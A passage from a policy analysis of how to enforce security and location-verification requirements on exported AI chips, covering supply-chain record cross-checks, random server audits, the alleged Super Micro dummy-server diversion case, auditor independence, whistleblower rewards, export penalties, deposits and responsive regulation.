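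Older chips are harder to deal with because the maker could divide its existing key but couldn't prove that it hadn't kept a copy. For new chips, the holders could generate the key jointly so that nobody ever has all of it.

Foreign buyers' trust in the chip also depends on who holds the key shares. Splitting the Clipper chip's keys between two US government agencies did little to reassure a buyer who distrusted Washington. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for rival blocs of countries, in which each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the two disagree. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. An export rule doesn't need such an elaborate design, and the lock would bring back Nvidia's strongest objection.

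### Comparing records along the supply chain

Regulators can check a company's reports against other companies' records. Several companies handle each chip, and each keeps its own records for its own reasons, so a false report from one should conflict with another's records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips and a record of every change of ownership, backed by supply-chain audits. The proposal is part of a plan to pause dangerous AI training, but the record-keeping would be much the same for an export rule.

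Suppose the companies report these figures for one model of chip, all invented:

| Who reports | What the company reports | Total accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging companies | 1,000,000 working chips delivered to the maker | 1,000,000 |
| Chip maker | 970,000 sold, 25,000 in stock, 5,000 scrapped | 1,000,000 |
| Server builders | 950,000 sold in servers, 20,000 in stock | 970,000 |
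| Data centres | 925,000 in use, 10,000 in transit or under repair | 935,000 |

Suppose the foundry's figures match the maker's, and the maker's sales match what the server builders received, but the server builders sold 950,000 chips and the data centres can account for only 935,000. Somebody has to explain the other 15,000, worth $450 million at $30,000 each. The totals don't show who has them, but each missing chip's serial number can be traced to an invoice that names the customer.

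The count should begin with packaged chips that have passed their final test, because a foundry can't predict exactly how many working chips it will get from a batch of silicon wafers. If a million chips are possible and the share that works is uncertain by two percentage points, 20,000 chips could go missing unnoticed.

Tax collection offers some evidence that this approach works. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the checking stage of their system to tax audits, but tax agencies get much of their power from matching records before any audit. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wage income, which their employers also report, and 55% of income that hardly anyone else reports. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so the extra report doesn't explain the whole difference.

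Cross-checks fail when the companies whose records are compared collude. A foundry has little reason to help hide a diversion, because it gets paid for its chips wherever they end up. But a server builder's sales manager and a dishonest customer both gain from the same false record. The data centre's inventory is the least reliable record in the table, because a smuggler who runs a data centre writes it himself.

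The version of the Chip Security Act offered to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would allow Commerce to build such a register but wouldn't require it. Commerce could presumably make foundries contribute to the register, even though they wouldn't have to provide a security mechanism. Rehman argues that Commerce should keep one, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty.

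The register would also have a gap, because the bill applies no requirements to chips inside the United States. Both the Texas and the Florida smuggling cases involved American companies. A chip that a Texas reseller buys for "domestic use" and then ships abroad under a false description might never enter the register. Makers could close much of this gap by reporting the serial numbers of chips they sell at home, without having to track them there. If one of those chips then turned up in Malaysia, investigators could start tracing it from the original sale.

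### How many servers an inspector has to check

Somebody still has to visit the data centres, but an inspector doesn't need to look at every machine. Suppose a share *f* of a customer's servers is missing. If the inspector picks one at random from the list, the chance that it is there is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* random picks are all there is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

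1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share missing | 20 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. Checking 59 randomly chosen servers gives about the same chance of detecting a 5% loss among 1,000 servers as among 100,000, so inspecting a huge data centre needn't take much longer than inspecting a medium one. Small losses are much harder to detect, but smuggling tends to be concentrated, and the first check would expose a shell company that had sent its whole order to China.

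The inspector has to choose which servers to check from the seller's delivery records, because a customer that has diverted 500 servers will leave them off its own list. The inspector should sample servers rather than individual chips, because checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one.

An honest site can fail the check as well. If 0.5% of its servers are away for repair, 300 checks will find at least one missing server 78% of the time. The inspector then needs the repair company's records, and should ask the site to explain before imposing a penalty.

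The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing server. If the inspector spots a substitute only half the time, *f* effectively halves, and 59 checks have a 78% chance of detecting a 5% loss, instead of 95%. If the smuggler has copied the label onto a dummy and the inspector reads only the label, even 3,000 checks will not reveal the loss.

### The dummy servers

Prosecutors say this happened in the Super Micro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the real servers had already gone to China when the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the South-East Asian customer was supposedly storing them. The replicas were on display for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and the defendants later prepared some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance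 cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

The alleged deception went beyond the dummies. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and started audits. The indictment alleges that two defendants who worked for Super Micro got the holds lifted, and that one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases to suggest that the customer had enough data-centre space. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported an allegation that a defendant sent one auditor photos and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was away being entertained at the customer's expense.

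Ting-Wei Sun, the broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", has pleaded guilty, but Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant (Supermicro, 2026, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*), and its chief executive has said that the defendants deceived the company too.

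A signed reply from the chip would have exposed the dummy servers in minutes. The inspector would pick a server, have someone switch it on, and send its GPUs a fresh random number to sign. A replica can't sign anything, and a real server with the wrong sticker would return an identity that didn't match it. If the warehouse didn't have enough power to run the servers, inspectors could take a few to a building that did. This is a good reason to combine audits with a signing feature on the chip.

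### Why inspections should be unannounced

Staging thousands of dummies takes time, and the alleged conspirators knew when to have them ready. With enough warning, a smuggler could also bring real servers back for the day or borrow some from another data centre. In the formula, *f* is the share missing on the day of the visit, and advance notice lets the customer reduce *f* to zero.

Inspectors therefore have to give less notice than it would take to replace the missing servers. Flying several hundred servers back from China and clearing customs would probably take days, but borrowing others from across the city could take one night. Checking the chips' signed identities would expose borrowed servers, because their chips would have the wrong identities. Twenty-four hours' notice might then be enough, which is what the International Atomic Energy Agency normally gives under its strongest inspection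 agreements.

The June text of the Chip Security Act accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. It doesn't specify who carries them out, how much notice the customer gets or how auditors confirm that a machine is real. The audit that prosecutors describe at Super Micro's customer could have met that wording. But the text doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring unannounced visits, so the final rule could include both random and scheduled inspections, as Rehman recommends.

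Data centres have good reasons to want notice of inspections. They restrict access for security, and a visitor could damage equipment or see whose machines are there. American officials also have no general right to enter a building in Malaysia. A chip maker could solve much of this by having customers agree in their contracts to admit named inspectors within a day. Nvidia already makes Fleet Intelligence a condition of doing business, so it could presumably require this too.

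### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An inspector who arrives without warning can still write a false report. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

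The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which carried on as before. For the others, the regulator made several changes together:

- It assigned the auditors at random.
- It paid them from a common pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
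- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish.

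The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the regulator introduced most of them at once. Random assignment alone might have done little if the auditors had expected nobody to check their work. Counting servers in Johor is also very different from measuring smoke in Gujarat, and a single diverted shipment of servers can be worth more than a factory. Larger sums make bribery more tempting, so chip audits probably need more repeat checks than Gujarat's pollution audits did.

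However, the conflict of interest is the same. If Commerce lets a chip maker or its customer hire the auditor, it will recreate the old Gujarat system, and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment suggests how that could go wrong. Commerce could instead approve a list of audit companies, assign them by lottery and send its own staff to repeat a tenth of their checks. The same method would suit the laboratories that test firmware. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

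### Rewards for insiders

The people most likely to know about a diversion or a neglected security flaw work for the companies involved. They usually have little to gain by speaking up and could lose their jobs. A whistleblower reward gives them a reason to report by paying them a share of any resulting fine.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where insiders can often claim part of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

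Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a similar scheme for chip smuggling in April 2025. Their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects because of their information, and would protect them from retaliation. On a $200 million fine, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. The bill isn't among the three export control bills that The Business Times lists in the House's final defence package.

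Rewards for whistleblowers would help most where technical checks are weakest. Laboratory tests can find a flaw in a location check, but they can't find the email in which a manager told engineers not to fix it. A sales assistant in Singapore may know that a customer's data centre doesn't exist. But large rewards also attract people with grudges and weak evidence, and BIS staff would have to read every tip. Because the reward comes from a fine, an employee who reports deliberate but lawful delay would get nothing.

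### Trackers in the boxes

The US government also collects some evidence without the companies' help. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. They did this only for shipments under investigation that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carried the story. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips (Crouse, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, 2025). US investigators have used trackers like this for decades, Fortune (2025) noted, but they are fairly new to chip shipments.

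A hidden tracker meets the design rule unusually well, because neither the maker nor the customer controls it. Dell told Reuters it wasn't aware of any such programme. Unlike a location check on the chip, a tracker also works while the chips are still in their boxes.

However, traders in China told Reuters that they routinely search diverted servers for trackers. A tracker in the packaging is also useless once smugglers repack the servers, as prosecutors allege the conspirators did in the Super Micro case, using unmarked boxes, before sending the servers to China. Tracker batteries also run out eventually. Trackers are good for building a criminal case against a suspect, but they can't show where millions of chips are.

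Investigators could also use trackers to test the other checks. If a tracker shows that a shipment has reached Shenzhen while the customer's monthly report lists it in Johor, the regulator learns that the report is false and whether the maker's location system detected the diversion. The regulator would learn more about how well that system works from a dozen such cases than from demonstrations.

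### Secrecy, cost and staff

Chip makers can reasonably object that these checks would expose their trade secrets. Firmware source code is valuable, and competitors would want a full list of customers. The June bill would extend the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act to information that Commerce collects under the bill. Engineers from the testing laboratory could read the source code on the maker's premises, on computers with no outside connection. For the cross-checks, companies would send their serial numbers to the government, not to one another, and could leave out prices.

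A central register of the world's AI chips would still be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and confidentiality clauses would not stop hackers. The regulator could reduce the damage from a breach by storing records of sensitive sites separately and deleting the records of scrapped chips. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the bill directs Commerce to clarify how its rules would work in those countries.

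Inspections and chip testing would cost little compared with the value of the chips exported. If inspectors visited 500 foreign sites twice a year, in pairs, and each visit took three days with travel, they would need 6,000 working days a year, or 30 full-time inspectors. At $400,000 each, including travel and interpreters, the inspectors would cost $12 million a year. Buying 1,000 chips a year for testing, at $50,000 each, would add $50 million, though the laboratory could resell most of them. The total of $62 million is about three cents for every $100 of chips that Nvidia would export at its current rate, if half its data-centre sales go abroad.

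The same sum is very large for BIS. Congress gave the agency $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before, and that has to cover everything from machine tools to sanctions on Russia. The Center for a New American Security reported in June 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. One person can't make 1,000 surprise visits a year, and a rule that relies on BIS's present staff to do the checking would mostly go unenforced.

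Private auditors and laboratories could do most of the checking if the industry paid for them through a common pool, as Gujarat's plants would under a permanent version of the experiment. BIS would then need only enough staff to assign the auditors, repeat some of their checks and investigate discrepancies. The Export Control Reform Act doesn't allow the agency to charge for licence applications, so Congress would probably have to authorise the levy. Chip makers may oppose it, but at three cents per $100 they would struggle to argue that they can't afford it.

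## Making compliance the profitable choice

Detecting a violation does little good if the company still profits from it after paying the fine. The best evidence on whether fines exceed those profits comes from the penalties BIS has imposed on other technology companies for sales to China.

### What companies have paid

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to many products made abroad with American technology. Seagate kept selling hard drives to Huawei after the only two other hard drive makers stopped. According to BIS (2023), Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for $1.1 billion over about 13 months and offered Huawei more than $1 billion in credit to buy them. Seagate settled for $300 million, although its chief executive said the company had believed the sales were legal.

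BIS estimated that the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. But Seagate's gross margin was about 27% at the time, which implies a gross profit of roughly $300 million, so the penalty did little more than cancel the gain. Seagate is also paying in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs*. At a 10% discount rate, those payments were worth only about $240 million when they began.

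Cadence, which sells chip design tools, paid far more relative to the sales involved. In 2015 the US government put a Chinese military university on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university, using an alias for it. The subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. BIS (2025) valued the exports at $45.3 million. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, so it would have lost money even if every dollar of those sales had been profit.

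Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, sent $126 million of machines to South Korea for assembly and then, without a licence, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The buyer was the chip manufacturer SMIC, according to the market research firm TrendForce. BIS (2026) imposed the legal maximum penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the sales. At the company's gross margin of about 47%, the penalty was more than four times the gross profit on the sales. The Justice Department closed its own investigation without taking action.

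Four months later, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). The last column of the table below applies each company's penalty rate to a seller with Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%.

| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty per $100 of sales | Result for a seller with Nvidia's margin, per $100 of sales |
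|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | $27 | Keeps $48 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | $309 | Loses $234 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | $200 | Loses $125 |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | $50 | Keeps $25 |

At the penalty rates Seagate and Bosch paid, a company with Nvidia's profit margin would still make money if BIS caught every illegal sale. Penalties are rising, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But BIS still settles most cases for less than the maximum, as the legal news site Mondaq points out, so a company planning ahead will expect a typical penalty.

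Delay also weakens the stronger penalties. Cadence's illegal sales began in 2015, and it settled in 2025. If the average sale came seven years before the penalty, the $140 million penalty was worth about $72 million at the time of sale, again at a 10% discount rate. If payment had been immediate, a 32% chance of that penalty would have been enough to deter the sales, even counting all the revenue as profit. With the delay, the chance had to be 63%.

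### Fines based on the gain

Because the current cap depends on the value of the sale, it deters high-margin companies least. A fine based on profit would fix this. If the fine is *k* times the gain, breaking the rule stops paying when

*p* ≥ 1/*k*,

whatever the company's margin. A fine of five times the gain would deter any company that saw at least a 20% chance of paying it. For a $100 million sale at Nvidia's margin, that fine would be $374 million, well above the current $200 million cap on civil penalties, so Congress would have to change the law.

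The main difficulty is working out the gain. The estimate of Seagate's profit differs by a factor of two depending on whether one uses gross or net margin, and a company that sabotaged a location check might have gained sales in dozens of countries. The law could presume that the gain equals the company's published gross margin times the affected sales. The company, which has the records, would then have to prove any lower figure.

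### Losing the right to export

BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting. BIS gave Seagate a five-year order but suspended it, so the ban would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms of its settlement. The threat of a ban gives a company a reason to comply after it has paid the fine.

BIS has carried out such a threat against a large company. In April 2018 it activated a suspended export ban against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had lied about disciplining staff involved in earlier violations. ZTE depended on American parts, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened on its behalf, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

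A full ban on Nvidia would be even harder to sustain, so BIS needs narrower bans that it would be willing to use. It could refuse new licences for one chip model, one region or one type of customer until the maker fixed a fault. If half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from exports, stopping a tenth of its exports for a month would delay about $1.8 billion of sales. The gross profit on those sales, about $1.3 billion, is more than four times Seagate's penalty.

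But even a partial suspension hurts honest customers, and it may hardly hurt the maker when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can't ship to Malaysia, for example, it can sell the same chips to Microsoft.

### Making executives answerable

Prosecutors have mostly charged people at smaller companies or people close to the deals. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Charges against executives can cost shareholders money. Super Micro's shares fell 20% the day after prosecutors unsealed the case against its co-founder and two others (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026).

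A signed certificate would make it easier to prove what an executive knew. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify their financial reports, and those who wilfully sign a false certificate face up to 20 years in prison. A chip rule could require a named executive to certify every quarter that the location check works as approved and that the company has reported every serious fault it knows about.

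Convictions would still be difficult. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Companies might also have someone with little power to fix problems sign, so the rule should require the chief executive to sign as well as the compliance chief.

Employers can discipline staff without a criminal trial. BIS says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' shipments no longer work there. Pay can also affect compliance. Cadence's sales staff in China, for example, earned commissions on the illegal sales. A chip maker could hold back commissions on large foreign orders for two years and cancel them if the chips go missing in that time.

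### Licences that depend on a working check

A fine comes years after a violation, but a licence condition can affect the next shipment. Suppose a foreign data centre orders $1 billion of chips and BIS licenses ten deliveries of $100 million. The maker may send the second delivery only after location checks show that the chips in the first are at the approved site. A customer who planned to divert the whole order could divert at most $100 million of chips before deliveries stopped. The maker would also lose sales while its check was broken, so it would have a commercial reason to repair it quickly.

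The condition also gives the maker a reason to want every chip to pass. A check too lenient to flag any problem would let deliveries continue, so someone other than the maker has to test the check and judge the results.

BIS can use this method only where it requires a licence. The new licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, has an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Big American cloud companies are probably less likely to smuggle chips than an unknown neocloud. But if the exception is easy to qualify for, smugglers will look for an American company to buy on their behalf, as they allegedly did in the Texas and Florida cases.

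### Deposits

If a chip maker has to put down a deposit, the government can penalize it for missing chips without proving what anyone knew. For a $1 billion sale to a risky customer, the maker might deposit $200 million with the government and get a fifth back each year that location checks show the chips are still where they should be. If the chips disappear, the government keeps the rest. ZTE's $400 million escrow worked similarly, since the US government could take the money if ZTE broke its new agreement.

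The deposit would increase the expected loss for a maker that avoids inspecting its customers. In the earlier example of a $1 billion customer, the maker's expected fine was only $50 million because prosecutors had to prove that it knew about the diversion. If independent checks had an 80% chance of exposing the diversion before the government returned any money, the deposit would raise the expected loss by $160 million. That would be more than enough to deter the sale when chips are scarce and the smuggler pays only 5% above the next buyer, but not in a slump, when the maker could earn $748 million on the sale.

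Deposits would also cost honest companies money. At 5% interest, tying up the deposit would cost $30 million over the five years, or 3% of the sale. If BIS demanded deposits on all of Nvidia's exports, the company would have to deposit about $43 billion a year. Deposits therefore make sense only for sales to customers with a short history or unclear ownership. Returning most of the deposit when a maker promptly reports missing chips would give it a reason to report them. Without that refund, theft could cost an honest maker as much as smuggling would.

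The Chip Security Act doesn't mention deposits. Commerce might be able to require them as licence conditions, but the requirement would be much safer in court if Congress clearly authorised it.

### Rewards for compliant chips

Governments can also reward compliance directly. The June 2026 text offered in the U.S. House of Representatives would direct the Commerce Department to develop incentives for the industry to adopt security mechanisms. The department's report to Congress would have to include any recommendations for loosening the limits on where companies may export chips with these mechanisms.

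Selling sooner has some value to a chip maker in itself. If a working check brought $10 billion of sales forward by 60 days, the time value of that money at 10% a year would be about $164 million. Access to an otherwise closed country would be worth far more. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that confidence about where chips go would let the United States spread its AI technology more aggressively.

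Government purchasing is a weaker reward for Nvidia. The Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer will use 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). That is only about four days of Nvidia's sales, but the same order would matter much more to AMD. If a government promised to buy from whichever company first passed an independent test, AMD might therefore build a working check, and Nvidia would then find it harder to call one infeasible.

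Rewards fail when a company can earn them just by having the feature. A maker could get faster licences for a check that nobody uses, so the reward should depend on how many chips respond to the check and how many test diversions it detects. Rewards are also hard to withdraw once customers and foreign governments rely on them.

### Writing a rule for a reluctant company

Most of these instruments do nothing about minimal compliance, so the drafting has to reduce the number of lawful ways to do little.

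Commerce could define the duty by its result. For example, it could secretly move 100 chips from their approved sites and require the maker's system to report at least 90 of them within 30 days. The maker could choose any method that passed. A test this small gives only a rough estimate (if the system reports 90 chips, its true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%), but it directly measures how well the system detects moved chips, which is the purpose of the rule.

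Another measure based on results could build on the House text, which would require Commerce, in its later reviews, to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale. If a smuggler could spend $2 million on a method that works on 10,000 chips, hiding each chip would cost $200. A check on a $30,000 chip should cost much more than that to defeat.

Anti-avoidance clauses cover products or transactions that a company arranges mainly to escape a duty. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), BIS held in the Applied Materials case that assembly and testing in South Korea hadn't turned the machines into foreign products, because the work there used little or nothing made outside the United States. BIS was interpreting its existing rules after the fact. A clause written in advance would give companies and regulators more certainty.

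Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax is a useful model. Since 2013 it has let the tax authority cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, though the authority must first consult an independent panel. A chip rule could extend the location duty to a product that a maker designed mainly to avoid it. To protect engineers from surprises, a maker should be able to show Commerce a design in confidence and get a binding answer within, say, 60 days.

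Numerical limits also need regular revision. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends periodically revisiting which computing technologies governments control, and leaving small-scale computing out. Commerce could recalculate the limits every January from the performance of the best chips on sale, using tests of both training and running models. If the formula were published, a chip maker couldn't rely on last year's gap for long, but it could still predict roughly where the limit would be when its next chip came out.

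A default method would keep chip makers from delaying location verification by failing to agree on how to do it. The Chip Security Act doesn't prescribe a method, which the Foundation for American Innovation presents as an advantage. But if a rule requires the industry to agree on one, the company that most prefers the current situation can hold the rule up by continuing to disagree. Commerce could announce that a ping-based check will apply from a certain date unless a maker proves that an alternative works at least as well.

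Congress has used this method before, though against a regulator. In 1984 it passed a law that would automatically ban the burial of untreated hazardous waste if the Environmental Protection Agency didn't set treatment standards by certain dates. The agency, which often missed deadlines, issued the last set of standards on time in May 1990. For a default to work here, Commerce would have to test that its ping check is safe before the deadline. Otherwise, the maker could reasonably object that the government was forcing insecure software onto its customers.

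### Foster's operating licences

Regulation could escalate to operating licences, the subject of a bill Representative Foster plans to introduce. According to Newsroom America, a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would make smuggled chips less valuable, whereas a location check makes smuggling easier to detect. If the system worked, a smuggled chip couldn't join a cluster, so a Chinese buyer would have little reason to pay for it.

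It would also bring back Nvidia's strongest security objection, the danger of mass shutdown. That makes the bill a poor first step, but it might be useful as a threat. A company that expects operating licences to be required if location checks fail has a good reason to make the checks work.

The threat of a stricter rule won't motivate chip makers to cooperate if they expect the rule anyway. Foster wants both location checks and operating licences, so Nvidia might conclude that cooperating on the checks would only bring the licences sooner. Congress could solve this by making the stricter rule depend on results. For example, it might require operating licences only for makers whose location checks detected fewer than 80% of test diversions after two years. Nvidia could then avoid the licences by building a check that meets that standard.

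### The case for starting with cooperation

Designing every rule for a company that is unwilling to comply can waste its employees' knowledge and goodwill. If officials treat each fault as sabotage, engineers will send every question through lawyers, and the company will volunteer no information.

Penalties can weaken people's sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. The fines were only a few dollars, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a $252 million penalty. But small fines for reporting failures could similarly lead a chip maker to treat a duty as a minor business expense.

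Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a way to combine cooperation with punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion, move to harsher sanctions if the company resists, and ease off when it cooperates again. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid because the regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom most often. A version for chip security might work like this:

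| Step in the pyramid | What BIS might do about a broken location check |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Help the maker diagnose a fault it has reported |
| Warning | Set a public deadline for the repair |
| Civil penalty | Fine the maker for each chip exported after the deadline |
| Criminal penalty | Refer a deliberate cover-up to prosecutors |
| Suspension | Stop licences for the affected model |
| Revocation | Issue a denial order |

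A regulator that can impose severe sanctions can often rely on milder measures, because a company that believes the regulator would use the harshest one will respond to a phone call.

The approach depends on the company valuing its future treatment. Suppose cooperation earns a maker lighter supervision worth *S* a year, and cheating brings in an extra *G* a year until BIS discovers it, after which the maker loses the lighter supervision permanently. If *p* is the yearly chance of discovery and *r* the maker's discount rate, honesty pays when

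*p* × *S* > *r* × *G*.

If cheating brings in $374 million a year, the discount rate is 10% and the chance of discovery is 20%, lighter supervision has to be worth more than $187 million a year to the company for compliance to be more profitable. If the chance of discovery falls to 5%, that threshold rises to $748 million. Rewarding cooperation with lighter supervision therefore depends on good detection as much as punishment does, and it gives little incentive to a company that may not exist next year.

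### When one company dominates

Responsive regulation suits some features of the AI chip market. BIS will deal with Nvidia and AMD for many years, so each side can remember how the other behaved. A small agency can also get to know two companies much better than it could know hundreds. Resellers and shell companies can take the profit and dissolve, so deposits, licence conditions and prosecution work better against them than a series of warnings.

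Nvidia's dominance makes the top step of the pyramid, a ban on its exports, harder to threaten credibly. If nobody believes that BIS would impose the ban, the milder steps lose much of their force, which is why the partial suspensions matter. With only one large supplier, BIS also has little basis for comparison when Nvidia says that a repair needs 18 months.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that close cooperation could let a company capture its regulator. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. For chips, some of that information would be secret, but independent security researchers with clearance could take the groups' place.

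Even when BIS negotiates with a dominant supplier, it should probably make independent tests, surprise audits and reports of failed checks compulsory from the start, because without them it can't tell whether the company is cooperating. BIS can then be flexible about methods and honest mistakes. For example, if Nvidia finds a fault, reports it within days and fixes it within a month, a fine would achieve very little.

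### A government with its own stake in sales

All of this assumes the government wants to enforce the rule. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved H20 sales to China on condition that it received 15% of the proceeds. It later set a 25% share for the H200. At that rate, its share of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter would be $600 million, about two and a half times BIS's budget for the year.

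The way the government collects the money also complicates one of its safeguards, independent testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration had the H200s travel from Taiwan through the United States, where it can charge a tariff on them as imports, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. The testing during this stop may still be valuable, but the government has a financial reason to want chips to arrive for testing and then leave for China.

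A government that takes a share of chip sales has a reason to approve more exports. It also has a reason to stop smuggling, because it earns nothing from smuggled chips. But revenue and enforcement can conflict, most of all when an investigation threatens a large legal customer or the chip maker itself.

The government also has interests beyond money. The administration wants to export complete packages of American AI technology, most of which are built on Nvidia's chips, and federal laboratories use the same chips. The Commerce Department both promotes and polices American exports. Congress can limit how much these interests weaken enforcement by making the main duties compulsory, requiring published reasons for waivers and settlements, and sending any revenue to the general budget under a fixed formula. These measures would not force a reluctant president to enforce the rule, but they would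 make inaction easier for Congress and the courts to see.

### When buyers can turn to foreign chips

A strict rule may also push buyers towards suppliers outside its reach. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build separate supply chains, among the risks of governing AI through computing power. The Seagate case shows that a rule's effect depends on the buyer's alternatives. Huawei has designed its own AI chips, but it couldn't simply do the same with hard drives. It had no other supplier of them, so Seagate's sales did real damage to the policy.

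The effect of a buyer switching from US chips to Huawei's depends on where the buyer is. If a Chinese developer gives up on smuggled Nvidia chips and buys from Huawei, the export control has largely worked, because the developer gets a weaker or scarcer product. If an honest data centre in the Gulf switches, the United States loses a sale and any information about how the customer uses its chips. But as long as US equipment controls limit Huawei's production, each chip Huawei sells in the Gulf is one that a Chinese developer can't have.

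That protection will shrink if Huawei's output grows. The House text requires Commerce to assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year, which is sensible as long as Commerce publishes the prices, performance and quantities behind its conclusion. Otherwise a chip maker could blame tracking for every order it lost to a cheaper rival. If the American chip does the same work for 30% less, the cost of a software check is unlikely to deter many buyers, but a credible fear of remote shutdown might. A legal ban on kill switches could therefore protect American sales better than a weaker location rule would.

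### Penalties that discourage disclosure

Heavier fines have one more drawback, which is that they can make a company less willing to report itself. BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty for a serious violation when the company discloses it voluntarily. Suppose the full fine is *f* and disclosure reduces it to *a* × *f*. A company that has already broken the rule saves money by reporting only if

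*a* × *f* < *p* × *f*, or *a* < *p*.

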